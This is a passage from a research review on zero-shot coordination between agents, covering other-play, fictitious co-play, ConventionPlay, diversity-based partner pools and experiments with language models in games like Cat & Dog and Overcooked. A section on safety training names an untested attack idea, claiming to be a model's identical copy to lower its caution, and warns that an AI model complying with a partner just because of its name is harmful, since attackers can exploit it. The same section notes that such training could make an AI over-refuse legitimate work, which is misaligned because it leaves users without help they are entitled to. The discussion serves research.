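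The definition is also too loose because it can treat words with different meanings as interchangeable. If Alice had a screen instead of a light and could write either "cat" or "dog" on it without losing points, swapping the two words would be a valid symmetry, because the payoffs depend on Bob's guess and not on what the screen shows. An other-play pair would treat the words as noise and remove the wall for 5 points, while two strangers who read English would presumably score 10. The same problem arises with any message that only another agent reads, including "yes" and "no", but not with a command that a computer executes, since swapping "delete" with "list" changes what happens to the files.

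Hu and colleagues deliberately exclude shared meaning. They contrast their problem with the puzzle of where to meet a friend you have lost in New York, which people solve by using landmarks they both know. Language models have plenty of such common knowledge. Other-play in its full form would therefore train a model not to rely on words that its partner would interpret correctly, so any useful version has to relabel only what unfamiliar partners can't be expected to share.

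### A symmetric task and an indifferent model

A symmetry is a fact about the task. Whether a model respects it is a separate fact about the model's policy π, which has to satisfy

π(φ(a) | φ(τ)) = π(a | τ)

for every action a and history τ, where φ is the relabelling. In words, the model must do the same thing in the relabelled version, up to the relabelling. A network that starts from random weights has little reason to prefer one label over another until training gives it one. A pretrained model has preferences from the start, so a new prompt can leave every payoff unchanged and still change what the model does.

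Hayler and colleagues tested this directly with Cat & Dog. They put each model in a fixed position in the game and asked for its move 100 times, then repeated this with altered text but the same payoffs. In one variant, Alice chose between a red light and a blue light instead of on and off. In another, the whole description was in German.

Behaviour changed a lot, but in different directions for different models. With red and blue lights, OpenAI's GPT models removed the wall more often, while Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, two small open-weight models that had almost always removed it, did so less often. Qwen3-14B increasingly took the 1 point and ended the game, especially in the German version. Grok 4.1 Fast, Ministral and GPT-5 mini played badly in every version.

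Consistency under relabelling does not make a policy good, because a model can be consistently wrong. For example, in the standard version of the game, Grok 4.1 Fast and Ministral turned the light on regardless of which animal they saw, which gives Bob no information. Training that rewarded only consistency would not penalize this policy.

### Nine small games

Hayler and colleagues ran nine small games, each built around one kind of coordination problem, with two kinds of agent. A text agent reads the game so far and picks one move at a time. A code agent writes a Python program in advance that plays both roles, and the experimenters then pair half of it with half of a program from another run or another model. The prompts explained that the partner would be independent and told the models to aim for high cross-play scores, so the failures did not come from models expecting self-play.

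When Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 clashed in Cat & Dog, Gemini, playing Alice, wrote that there was no inherent reason to prefer either convention and that removing the wall guaranteed 5 points. It still tried for 10 points, reasoning that an "action" usually goes with "Option A", which here was the cat. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, read the light as an active warning and never considered ending the game for half a point.

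Like GPT-5.2, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think removed the wall less often when told that their partner was an identical copy. When the animal was a dog, their rates fell from over 95% to around 50%. If each model consistently favored one convention as natural, this information should have helped, because a copy would favor the same one. Instead, the models acted as though a shared convention existed when it didn't.

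The text agents Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.2 had high failure rates in seven of the nine games, including Cat & Dog. A failure is a score at or below a threshold, such as 0 in Cat & Dog. Grok's failure rate was 53% in Cat & Dog but only 4% in another game. Hayler and colleagues still count 4% as high because they think games this simple should produce almost no failures. Each model played with copies of itself, so the tests provide little evidence about coordination with strangers, but they suggest that the models lack a reliable method even in the easiest case.

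Stronger models did not consistently do better, and neither did models with more time to think. GPT-5 mini averaged 3.23 points in Cat & Dog at low reasoning effort and 0.86 at high effort, because it more often invented a shared convention and assumed that its partner would follow it. Among newer models the effect of extra reasoning ran the other way:

| Share of games in which Alice removes the wall | Low effort | Medium | High |
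|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |

GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than the older GPT-5.2, and Qwen3-Max-Thinking, with about a trillion parameters, did worse than Qwen3-14B. Gemini 3.1 Pro did score exactly 5 as Alice with each of four partners, whereas its predecessor had risked using the light, but that was in only 20 games. These results don't support the hope that the next model will be capable of zero-shot coordination by default.

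### Where shared meaning helps, and where it gets in the way

The effect of shared meaning is clearest in code agents. The table gives scores from Hayler and colleagues, averaged over five models: Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast.

| Game | Safe option | Both halves of one program | Halves from different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat & Dog | 5 | 9.75 | −0.51 |
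| Tiny Hanabi, two equally good codes | 8 | 9.87 | 9.53 |
| Tiny Hanabi, one best code | 8 | 9.48 | 6.48 |
| Ten-round signalling game | 50 | 96.33 | 25.49 |

In Tiny Hanabi each player holds a card, either 1 or 2. The first player picks A, B or C, and the second player sees this choice before picking. If both pick B, they score 8 whatever the cards are, but to score 10 every time, the first player has to reveal their card through their choice. In the version with two equally good codes, the first player can use A for card 1 and C for card 2, or the reverse. A method that ignores labels can't distinguish these codes, so it scores 8. The language models mostly matched the letters to the numbers in order, A for 1 and C for 2, and scored 9.53 with programs from other models. That gain comes entirely from a convention the models share because they learned from similar text.

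In the original version of Tiny Hanabi, only the reverse code, A for 2 and C for 1, earns 10 every time. Some models worked this out from the payoffs and others followed alphabetical order, so pairs that mixed the two approaches scored below the safe 8. Following alphabetical order hurt here, although it helped in a nearly identical game.

Another weakness of alphabetical order, as Cat & Dog shows, is that it can be applied in several ways. "Cat" comes before "dog" and "off" comes before "on", so one could pair the cat with the light off. Other programs ordered the switch as "on, off" and paired the cat with the light on. A partner with a German description would put *Hund* before *Katze*, reversing the order of the animals. In the ten-round signalling game, which replaces the animals with a blue and a red lever and the light with a square and a circle, the programs used three different conventions.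 One from Grok matched signals to levers in the order the prompt listed them. One from Gemini sorted both lists alphabetically and got the opposite pairing. One from DeepSeek revealed the correct lever in the first round, then used the square for "same as last time" and the circle for "changed".

Models do better when the meaning is in the content. In the game Hint-Guess, one player sees which card in the partner's hand is the target and must hint at it by showing a card from their own hand. A player with a copy of the target shows it, and a player without one shows a similar card or a card that could only sensibly point to the one remaining option. Text agents from four companies handled these cases much as people do. In the hardest type of hand, they gave the hint a person would give in 94% of games and won 92%, though each model gave hints in only 12 games of each type. Code agents did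 poorly because they sorted the cards and used positions in the sorted list as a code.

Evidence from a larger set of models points the same way. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, tested more than 20 models on questions where the only goal is to give the same answer as someone else. They took 28 multiple-choice questions from earlier experiments with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham and asked each one 90 times, in three random orders of the answers. They scored agreement with a coordination index, the chance that two randomly chosen players give the same answer:

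CI = Σ mⱼ(mⱼ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

Here n is the number of players and mⱼ is the number who chose answer j. If seven out of ten players choose one answer and three choose another, the index is (42 + 6)/90, or about 0.53. Multiplying the index by the number of possible answers makes it comparable across questions with more or fewer options.

The models often agreed as well as people did or better, without communicating. They did worse than people on the Nottingham questions, where the obvious answer tends to depend on culture, and relied on features like an option's position or whether it was in the middle. Extra reasoning did not clearly help. GPT-oss-120B often wrote a long justification and then picked the first option in a list that the experimenters had shuffled. Instructing the models to choose the answer most culturally relevant to humans did help, and raised their scores to human level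 or above on both sets of questions.

Choosing the first item in a list fails as a way to coordinate when two agents see the list in different orders, but choosing the culturally obvious answer still works. As a rough test, a trainer can relabel the features that two strangers could plausibly see differently and leave alone those they would both understand in the same way.

### Coordination-friendly definitions

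Hayler and colleagues try to fix the failures with a coordination-friendly definition, a short text about how to coordinate in general that independent developers could agree on and give to all their agents. It plays the role that the shared learning rule plays for agents that learn from scratch. The handwritten version tells the agent to reject a plan that relies on an arbitrary convention. The agent checks for this by asking whether the plan uses a signal that an equivalent signal could replace, or an assignment of roles that the players could just as well reverse.

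Giving text agents the definition was enough in Cat & Dog. Hayler and colleagues paired Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2 in all 16 combinations for five games each, and every combination scored exactly 5. Without the definition, averages ranged from −1 to 7. Showing the models worked examples of good coordination in three other games helped much less, and averages still ranged from −1 to 7.

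The benefit was smaller in other settings. When two copies of the same model played each other, the definition lowered Grok 4.1 Fast's failure rate in six of the nine games and GPT-5.2's in five. Neither this definition nor the automatically discovered one described below improved scores in a reduced version of Hanabi with three colours and three ranks. For code agents with programs from different models, the average in Cat & Dog rose from −0.51 to 4.46, but most other games had little gain.

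The drawback is excess caution. In the ten-round game, two copies of Grok 4.1 Fast had averaged 95.8 points by settling on a convention as they played. With the definition, they removed the equivalent of the wall in every round and scored exactly 50, and GPT-5.2 fell from 82.7 to 50. The definition also eliminated the helpful alphabetical code in Tiny Hanabi, where scores between different models' programs dropped from 9.53 to 7.10, below the safe score of 8. In a game where two players must take turns crossing a fragile bridge, Grok's failure rate rose from 14% to 30% because each player waited for the other to go first. Off-belief learning would have the same weakness in the ten-round game because it treats a partner's past signals as random.

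Hayler and colleagues prefer too much caution to relying on conventions that don't exist. That seems right for a single meeting where a mistake has serious consequences. It is less clearly right for long collaborations, where two agents have time to learn each other's signals but the definition discourages them from doing so.

They also had a search procedure write the definition. It works as follows:

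1. A language model drafts five one-sentence definitions.
2. The procedure scores a definition by taking a set of programs for a game, having a critic model revise each program until it complies with the definition, and averaging the scores of all pairs of different programs.
3. In each of 20 rounds, the procedure picks one of the best definitions so far and asks GPT-5.4 to add, remove or rewrite a point.
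4. If the new definition beats its parent on one randomly chosen game, it gets a full test on both training games, Cat & Dog and the bridge.
5. It stays in the pool if no other definition does at least as well on both games and better on one.

The winning definition was about two-thirds shorter than the handwritten one. The agent is instructed to prefer actions that make sense under several possible readings by the partner, and to avoid actions that work only if the partner guesses one unstated reason. The definition does not mention arbitrary conventions. It did better than the handwritten version with Grok 4.1 Fast as a text agent, even though the search had used only code agents. Scores between programs from different models also improved a little. When Hayler and colleagues tried the definition on other models, scores between separate programs from the same model did not improve.

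Both versions rely on the developers agreeing to use the definition. How much one side can gain by following it when the other doesn't depends on the game. In Cat & Dog, a careful Alice doesn't need the agreement, because anyone can guess correctly once the wall is gone, but a careful Bob whose partner only uses the light can do no better than half a point.

### What is left for safety training

Hayler and colleagues measured coordination, not safety. None of their games includes a harmful request, and every partner wants the same outcome as the agent. They also changed the prompt rather than the models' weights. A definition in the prompt appears alongside the partner's messages, so a hostile partner can argue against it, and it has no effect if a product's developer leaves it out. For future work, Hayler and colleagues suggest two ways to move the idea into training: rewarding a model for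 following the definition, or combining other-play and off-belief learning with the reinforcement learning methods now common for language models.

If a definition like this did carry over to safety, its most likely drawback would be over-refusal, because an agent that learns to avoid anything its partner might misread may also hold back on legitimate work. The result with identical copies also suggests a possible attack. If being told that a partner is a copy makes a model less cautious, an attacker could try claiming to be one. No one seems to have tested whether this makes models more likely to comply with harmful requests.

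All that remains of other-play is randomising surface features during training. Hu and colleagues describe their method as a special form of domain randomisation, an older technique in which a trainer varies irrelevant details so that a model learns to ignore them. Other-play differs by giving each agent its own variation at the same time.

Two lines of work have tried the general idea on language models, each with a single model and no partner. *Your Language Model May Think Too Rigidly* (2025) studies arithmetic questions whose statements can be reordered. Llama-3.2-3B, trained only on questions in logical order, did very well on that order and much worse on random or reversed order. Training on varied versions of the questions improved its scores, including on the kind of questions it had trained on.

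The other line uses reinforcement learning. *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (2026) builds on GRPO, a common method in which the model answers the same prompt several times and the trainer reinforces each answer according to how it compares with the group's average:

advantage = (r − μ) / (σ + ε)

Here r is the answer's reward, μ and σ are the group's mean and standard deviation, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The modified method shows the model the same question with its options in several orders and computes μ and σ over all the answers together.

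Suppose a model always answers "B", and the right answer is B in one order of the options and D in the other. If the trainer treats each order as its own group, every answer in a group gets the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. If the trainer pools the two orders, the right answers get an advantage of about +1 and the wrong ones about −1, so the model starts to lose its habit of answering "B". The method also rewards the model for choosing the same content across orders, so "B" followed by "D" counts as consistent if both stand for the same option.

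Both methods teach a model to ignore an irrelevant feature, but other-play also needs a second agent with its own private relabelling and a reward for the joint result. Hayler and colleagues' Permuted Levers game sets up that situation at test time. Each player sees five identical levers under a private numbering that stays fixed for ten rounds, so agreeing to pull "lever 1" doesn't help. Two copies of GPT-5.2 matched in 7.2 rounds out of 10 on average and two copies of Grok 4.1 Fast in 6.1, with almost no complete failures. It is encouraging for this kind of training that the models can coordinate without shared labels when they have several rounds to watch each other.

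In safety training, the trainer could randomize agent names, the order of tools and options, and the wording or language of the task separately for each agent at the start of every conversation. If the agent called "Planner" always sends legitimate requests in training, the model may learn to do whatever "Planner" asks, and an attacker then only has to use that name. If names vary at random, the model can't learn this shortcut and has to judge the request itself.

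The trainer must not shuffle real evidence of authority. If training swaps the developer's instructions with text from a random web page, the model learns to trust both equally, which is worse than the problem the shuffling was meant to solve. Treutlein and colleagues' condition on starting situations is a good guide here. Under that condition, a label that goes with permissions in deployment is not a symmetry and should stay fixed.

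Shuffling removes only the shortcuts that depend on features someone thought to shuffle. Hanabi agents trained with other-play still found a convention that didn't depend on which colour they hinted, and free text allows far more such conventions. Randomisation also prepares a model for the average variation, so an attacker can still search for one that works.

Surface shuffling has the practical advantage of not requiring access to the partner's weights. The trainer can relabel the text that a frozen partner reads and translate its replies back. Cat & Dog showed that pretrained models react to such changes, so the same frozen model behaves like a slightly different partner under each relabeling. These variations are easy to produce, but they are likely to differ less from one another than models with different training do.

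## Fictitious co-play and population training

A trainer who wants partners that differ in more than their labels can train many separately and then teach one agent to work with them all. Researchers use "training with a population" for several different procedures, and some papers use one name for two of them, so it helps to distinguish the procedures before comparing results.

### Three ways to use a population

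Population-based training originally had nothing to do with partners. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, introduced it to tune hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate that a trainer normally chooses by hand. The trainer starts a few dozen training runs in parallel, each with its own settings, and repeats these steps:

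1. Every run trains for a while and gets a score.
2. A run in the bottom 20% discards its weights and settings and copies those of a random run from the top 20%.
3. The run that copied multiplies each setting by 0.8 or 1.2, chosen at random, and goes on training.

At the end of population training, the trainer keeps the best model. Jaderberg and colleagues used the method for translation models, image generators and agents that play video games. On a set of 3D games, it reached an average score of 106% of human performance, compared with 93% for an equal number of runs that kept their random starting settings.

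In population play, a group of agents learn by playing with each other. The trainer pairs two of them at random for each episode, and both learn from the result. No agent copies another's weights.

Fictitious co-play trains a single agent with partners that have already finished learning. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) developed it in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* to train agents that cooperate well with people.

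Research on cooperation uses the name "population-based training" for different methods. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, trained pairs of agents from a population together and replaced the worst agents with copies of the best, slightly changing the copies' hyperparameters. They called this population-based training, although it combines the original method of that name with population play. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, use the name for training one agent against a pool of frozen partners, and *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2021) also describes a method of that kind. A poor result for "population-based training" in one paper may therefore not apply to the method of that name in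 another.

### Why agents that learn together become alike

Strouse and colleagues argue that population play in a common-payoff game encourages all the agents to play the same way. Suppose two chefs meet in a narrow passage and score a point if both step to their own right or both step to their own left. If 60% of the agents step right, stepping right scores 0.6 points on average and stepping left scores 0.4. Every agent therefore learns to step right more often, which raises the average score for stepping right further. Eventually the whole population follows this convention, and no agent practises with a partner who steps left.

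Competitive games, by contrast, often encourage variety. If 60% of players choose rock in rock-paper-scissors, paper earns the most, so rock becomes less common. But agents can still lose variety. Garnelo, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) point out in *Pick Your Battles* that when every agent trains against every other, they all have the same objective. In a small competitive game with three winning strategies, they trained 15 agents against each other and another 15 only against themselves. Some agents in the first group moved through the possible strategies together, while those in the second moved independently. Garnelo and colleagues therefore suggest giving each agent its own selection of opponents.

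Copying makes the problem worse because the replaced agent adopts the convention of the agent it copies. Carroll and colleagues found that their agents played very well together but, when paired with a human proxy (a model trained to imitate recorded human games), struggled to do as well as an agent that imitated people. Strouse and colleagues suspect that this population lost its variety because it had only three members. Their own population of 32, trained without copying, did significantly better than self-play, so learning together in a larger group has some value.

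### Building the pool and training the agent

Fictitious co-play has two stages, with the pool built before the agent starts to learn:

1. Train 32 agents by self-play, changing only the random seed that sets each network's starting weights.
2. Save a copy of each agent, called a checkpoint, every 10 million steps. A run of a billion steps produces 100 checkpoints.
3. Keep three checkpoints from each run: the untrained agent, the fully trained agent, and the one whose score is closest to half that of the fully trained agent.
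4. Freeze these 96 partners.
5. Train a new agent, drawing one partner at random from the pool for each episode and updating only the new agent.

The result approximates the best response to the pool, which is the policy with the highest average score over all the partners ρ₁ to ρ₉₆:

π* = argmax over π of (1/96) × [J(π, ρ₁) + J(π, ρ₂) + … + J(π, ρ₉₆)]

Partners trained from different seeds learn different conventions, for the same reason that two runs of Cat & Dog can give the light opposite meanings. Checkpoints add partners with different levels of skill and require no extra training, because every run passes through the weaker stages. The method takes its name from fictitious self-play, an older technique that trains agents against past versions of themselves in competitive games.

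### What freezing the partners does

When two agents in population play keep colliding, either can change its behavior, so the collisions may stop without either agent learning to notice what its partner is doing. If the partner is frozen, the learner has to be the one that adapts.

Suppose half the partners in a pool always step right and the other half always step left, and the pair meets ten times per episode, scoring a point each time both step the same way. A learner that always steps right scores 5 on average. A learner that picks a side at random the first time and then copies its partner's last move scores 9.5. Training therefore favours a policy that watches the partner and then matches it. This takes memory, so Strouse and colleagues used a network that carries information from one step to the next. The agent's parameters stay fixed when it meets a new partner, but it adapts because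 its policy takes account of what the partner has done so far in the episode.

Fictitious co-play can also work with partners that belong to another organisation, because the trainer needs to see a partner's actions but never has to update the partner's parameters. That suits language models, though a trainer would need some substitute for seeds and checkpoints.

The drawback is that the agent learns to defer to its partner. *ConventionPlay* (Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin, 2026) describes each self-play partner as a leader committed to one convention, and the agent trained with them as a follower that adopts its partner's convention, even a poor one. Strouse and colleagues also warn that their method does not rule out harm if a partner intends to harm others.

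### Tests in Overcooked

Strouse and colleagues tested fictitious co-play in Overcooked, a cooking game that Carroll and colleagues had adapted from a commercial video game. Two chefs share a small grid kitchen. They put three tomatoes in a pot, wait 20 steps for the soup to cook, put it on a dish and deliver it. Each delivery earns both chefs 20 points. At each step a chef can move in one of four directions, stand still, or use whatever is in front of it. In one of the five kitchens, the chefs block each other unless they circulate in the same direction. In another, a counter separates them, so one has to pass tomatoes and dishes to the other.

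The comparison included self-play, population play with 32 agents, and an agent trained to play with a model that imitated people. The researchers recorded people playing together and trained that model on half of the recordings. They used the other half to train a separate human proxy for testing.

They then paired each agent with three groups of held-out partners:

- the human proxy
- 60 self-play agents from new seeds, with four network designs and three stages of training
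- the five untrained agents among those 60.

They counted the soups that each pair delivered in 540 steps, averaged over the five kitchens and five training seeds.

Fictitious co-play beat all the other methods with every group. With the human proxy, it even beat the agent trained with an imitation of people. This comparison is slightly biased in the method's favor, because the researchers also used scores with the proxy to choose the pool size.

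### Varied skill and varied architecture

In ablations testing how much parts of their method contributed, Strouse and colleagues removed the untrained and half-trained checkpoints, leaving only the 32 fully trained agents in the pool. They also varied the partners' network architecture. Some networks had memory and others didn't, and layers were either 16 or 256 units wide. The number of self-play runs stayed at 32.

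| Mean deliveries with | Seeds and checkpoints | Seeds only | Seeds and architectures | Seeds, checkpoints and architectures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human proxy | 10.6 | 4.7 | 7.0 | 9.9 |
| Varied self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.6 | 11.1 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 | 3.2 | 8.4 |

Removing the checkpoints from the pool cut deliveries with the human proxy by more than half, and varying the architecture recovered only part of the loss. When the pool included checkpoints, varying the architecture did not increase deliveries.

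Dropping the checkpoints also shrinks the pool from 96 partners to 32, but size alone can't explain the loss. In a separate test, a pool of 12 partners (four seeds with three checkpoints each) gave 8.4 deliveries with the human proxy, compared with 4.7 for the 32 fully trained partners. In this game, then, a few partners of varied skill were more useful than many experts. Deliveries rose to 10.6 at 32 seeds but only to 10.8 at 128.

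The row for untrained agents suggests a reason. An agent that has practised only with experts can rely on its partner to do half the work, which an untrained partner won't do. But this row is the least surprising evidence for the method, because a third of the full pool is untrained agents much like those in the test.

The ablation is weaker evidence about architecture. Its four designs used the same learning algorithm, reward and kitchens. The experiment also did not vary training data or instructions, which differ between language models from different companies. The narrow networks may have been less skilled players too, so some of the benefit of varied architecture may have come from varied skill.

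### The study with people

The researchers then recruited 114 people online. Each played a short practice episode and then 20 one-minute episodes, four in each kitchen, with agents in random order. After every second episode, they reported which of their last two partners they preferred and how strongly. They earned 10 cents for each dish served.

On average, people delivered more soups with the fictitious co-play agent than with the self-play agent, the population-play agent, the agent trained with a model that imitates people, or the version of fictitious co-play without checkpoints (p < 0.001 for each comparison). In each kitchen, fictitious co-play did as well as the other methods or better.

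People also preferred it to every alternative, though the preference over the agent trained with an imitation of people was only just significant (p = 0.047). They preferred that agent, in turn, to the population-play agent, although the two did not differ significantly in deliveries.

Recordings of the games suggest why people liked the fictitious co-play agent. It moved more than the other agents in four of the five kitchens, which may mean it collided less often. In kitchens with two pots, it split its cooking between them about 55.5% to 44.5%, close to how people did, whereas the other agents strongly favoured one pot. One participant complained that some partners got stuck until the participant moved out of the way.

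### How much one game can show

Strouse and colleagues acknowledge that their agent learned only one task, with a known, fixed reward, and that a more complex game might need an unrealistically large pool of partners to cover all the strategies. They suggest that objectives that reward partners for being different could help.

Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) question what the Overcooked results measure. In *OvercookedV2*, they argue that most failures with strangers in the game come from situations an agent has never seen, such as a plate on an unusual counter. To test this, they trained ten agents by ordinary self-play and ten more that started their episodes from unfamiliar positions. They collected these positions by having the agents play with each other and saving every tenth state, and they updated the collection repeatedly during training. No agent trained with a partner from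 another run.

| Cross-play score | Ordinary self-play | Self-play from varied positions |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 96 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 138 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 59 | 140 |

In the other two kitchens, ordinary self-play agents already worked well with strangers, so much of the gap closed without any training to follow an unfamiliar convention. Checkpoints may help fictitious co-play partly in the same way, because untrained and half-trained partners stand and leave things in odd places. The ablation can't separate this benefit from the benefit of learning to work with partners of different skill.

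An agent trained with many partners in one Overcooked kitchen also learns little about other kitchens. Zhang and colleagues tested this in a simpler game where two agents must reach the same goal and stay there. Fictitious co-play did well with familiar goal positions but failed with new ones. It also failed in 100 newly generated Overcooked kitchens.

Cross Environment Co-Play keeps the frozen pool of seeds and checkpoints but trains both the partners and the agent in a wide range of generated kitchens. The agent also learns to predict the next state of the game, which requires it to anticipate its partner. In a study with 73 people, the new agent scored higher than a fictitious co-play agent in two of the original kitchens, although the fictitious co-play agent had trained in those kitchens and the new agent had never seen them. Self-play agents trained across many goal positions scored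 about half as much as the new method when both the goals and the partner were new, so varied environments were not enough by themselves.

### Learning many conventions or avoiding them

Fictitious co-play takes the opposite approach to other-play. It exposes the agent to many arbitrary conventions so that it can recognise its partner's.

The ten-lever game shows when each method works better. Other-play does far better over a single round. In a ten-round version, each player sees what the other pulled. An agent that copies its partner's last move then earns 9.11 on average with a self-play partner that always pulls the same lever, because it can only miss the first round. An other-play agent that always pulls the odd lever earns 0 with the same partner.

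However, two copying agents do badly together. If one starts with lever 3 and the other with lever 7, they swap levers in every round and never match. They earn points only if they match in the first round, so their average score is 1.11 out of 10. Agents could escape this by choosing at random after a mismatch, but training with a pool of fixed partners doesn't teach them to. Fictitious co-play is therefore better suited to ad hoc teamwork than to zero-shot coordination in its strict sense, where both developers use the same learning rule.

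Gessler and colleagues compared the two methods in six new kitchens that require communication, because only one chef can see which recipe to cook. In the "button" kitchens, a chef can press a button to reveal the recipe to its partner, much as Alice can remove the wall in Cat & Dog. In the "feedback" kitchens, the chefs learn whether a dish was right only after delivering it. In the "demonstration" kitchens, a chef must infer the recipe from the ingredients its partner uses. Chefs lose points for pressing the button or delivering the wrong dish, so scores can be negative.

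| Cross-play score | Self-play | Other-play | Fictitious co-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Button, simple | −55 | 4 | 46 |
| Button, ring | −12 | −9 | 6 |
| Feedback, simple | −81 | −3 | 6 |
| Feedback, wide | −30 | −11 | 23 |
| Demonstration, simple | 36 | 47 | 1 |
| Demonstration, wide | 40 | 62 | 13 |

Fictitious co-play did best in the first four kitchens and worst in the last two, but no method came close to the scores of at least 145 that self-play agents got with their own partners. Scores varied widely between pairs, and the researchers think a larger pool would have helped fictitious co-play. Other-play's score of 47 matches the earlier figure that Benintendi and colleagues more than doubled, so these scores depend heavily on implementation.

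Fictitious co-play, unlike other-play, needs neither a list of symmetries nor a compatibly trained partner, but it prepares the agent only for conventions that resemble those in the pool. Sriraman and colleagues argue that avoiding conventions is unrealistic for cooperation with people, who often settle on habits shaped by their own history even when a neutral choice exists.

### ConventionPlay

ConventionPlay, which Sriraman and colleagues published in October 2026, addresses the habit of deferring. Some partners know several conventions and would switch to a better one if the agent led the way. An agent trained by fictitious co-play has never met such a partner, so it settles for the first convention that works. ConventionPlay adds these partners to the pool:

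1. Train 30 to 40 agents by self-play with different random seeds.
2. Pair every agent with every other, and group the agents that score well with the same partners. Each group counts as one convention.
3. Train a set of adaptive partners. Each learns to respond to agents from a limited selection of the groups, always more than one but never all of them.
4. Train the final agent as the best response to the self-play agents and the adaptive partners together.

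The final agent can't tell at first which kind of partner it has, so it learns to test the partner. It tries a more valuable convention for a few rounds and returns to the partner's choice if the partner doesn't follow.

Sriraman and colleagues tested this in three games. In the matching game, both players have to choose the same action out of eight over 20 rounds. In the meeting game, they have to reach the same landmark out of six. In the building game, they take turns working on an object that they can make in five ways. The scores below are for versions in which every convention has a different value. They are percentages of each game's score range, and no agent could reach 100 because many partners don't know the best convention.

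| Game | Method | Partners with one convention | Trained adaptive partners | Hand-written adaptive partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | Fictitious co-play | 37.4 | 24.0 | 14.9 |
| Matching | ConventionPlay | 36.6 | 52.6 | 17.2 |
| Meeting | Fictitious co-play | 56.5 | 53.7 | 27.9 |
| Meeting | ConventionPlay | 60.6 | 66.1 | 36.6 |
| Building | Fictitious co-play | 38.9 | 14.5 | 24.8 |
| Building | ConventionPlay | 44.7 | 53.7 | 58.6 |

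The gains are largest with the trained adaptive partners, but the researchers made those partners with the same procedure they used for the training pool. The hand-written partners are a more independent test. With them, the gain shrinks to about two points in the matching game but remains large in the building game, where fictitious co-play's scores varied greatly between training runs. The researchers attribute the older methods' poor results in the building game to a deadlock in which each agent waits for the other to commit, much like the two copying agents in the lever game.

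Testing a partner slows coordination. With a partner that knows only the least valuable convention in the matching game, most other methods settle on that convention within three rounds, while ConventionPlay takes three to six. Its reported overall loss with such partners was at most about 5%. A few mismatched rounds matter little in a 20-round game, but they would matter more in a task where a single mismatch does lasting damage.

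The evidence also comes from games with at most eight known conventions, and the researchers set the number of conventions the grouping procedure looked for. Nobody could specify that number for conversations between language models.

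## What makes a set of training partners diverse

Fictitious co-play relies on random seeds to give its partners different conventions, but separate seeds can easily produce the same one. In *PopGen*, Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues (2026) trained five pools of four self-play agents on a game in which two players score by meeting at the same one of four landmarks. The agents in a pool favoured 2.8 different landmarks on average, and in one pool all four settled on the western landmark. Four agents that each picked a landmark at random would cover about 2.7, so the seeds produced no less variety than chance. But a learner trained with the all-west pool would rarely need to go to any other landmark.

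Several methods reward variety directly while training the partners. They define variety differently, and a learner gains much more from some kinds than from others.

### Rewarding different behaviour

Yan, Guo and colleagues, in *An Efficient End-to-End Training Approach for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, describe a method called TrajeDi, short for trajectory diversity. It trains a pool so that the partners' distributions over trajectories are as far apart as possible. A trajectory is the full record of states and actions in one game. The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is a standard measure of how far apart several distributions are:

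JSD = (1/K) × Σₖ Σ_τ Pₖ(τ) log( Pₖ(τ) / P̄(τ) )

K is the number of partners, Pₖ(τ) is the probability that partner k produces trajectory τ, and P̄(τ) is the average of Pₖ(τ) over the pool. The divergence is zero if all partners play alike and reaches its maximum, log K, if no trajectory could come from more than one partner.

Maximum entropy population-based training compares single actions instead of whole games. It gives the partners a bonus for the entropy of their average policy ρ̄, on top of the team reward r:

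maximise Σₖ E[ Σₜ ( rₜ + η H(ρ̄(· | oₜ)) ) ]

H is the entropy, oₜ is what the partner observes at step t, and η sets the size of the bonus. The entropy of the average policy splits into two parts:

H(ρ̄) = (1/K) Σₖ H(ρₖ) + JSD(ρ₁, …, ρ_K)

The entropy of a pool's average policy depends on how randomly each partner acts and how much the partners disagree. Suppose two partners meet the learner in a narrow passage. If one always steps left and the other always steps right, the average policy is 50–50 and its entropy is log 2, or about 0.69. The entropy is also 0.69 if each partner chooses left or right at random with equal probability. A diversity bonus based on this entropy is therefore the same for both pools, although only the first has two conventions for the learner to recognise.

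Once the pool is ready, this method makes the learner practise more often with the partners it does worst with. It ranks the partners by the learner's score with them, and each partner's chance of being drawn depends on its rank. In the simplest version, the partners in a pool of four have chances of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, from the lowest score to the highest.

### Different behaviour, same response

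Partners can behave very differently without teaching the learner anything new. Suppose the learner and its partner are cooks who must fetch onions and serve soup. Three possible partners only fetch onions, but one walks clockwise, one walks anticlockwise and one keeps pausing. A fourth partner only serves. The table gives invented scores for three ways the learner could respond.

| Learner | Onions, clockwise | Onions, anticlockwise | Onions, with pauses | Serves only |
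|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serves | 10 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Fetches onions | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Does both jobs | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

No two of the onion partners move alike, so a pool of all three has a divergence of log 3, or about 1.10, the highest possible for three partners. But the best response to each partner is to serve, so a learner trained with this pool learns only to serve and scores 0 with the fourth partner, which also serves. A pool of one onion partner and the serving partner has a divergence of log 2, but a learner trained with it would learn both jobs.

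Language models would probably make this problem worse, because two wordings of the same request are different trajectories. A trainer could collect a thousand partners that all ask for the same thing in different words.

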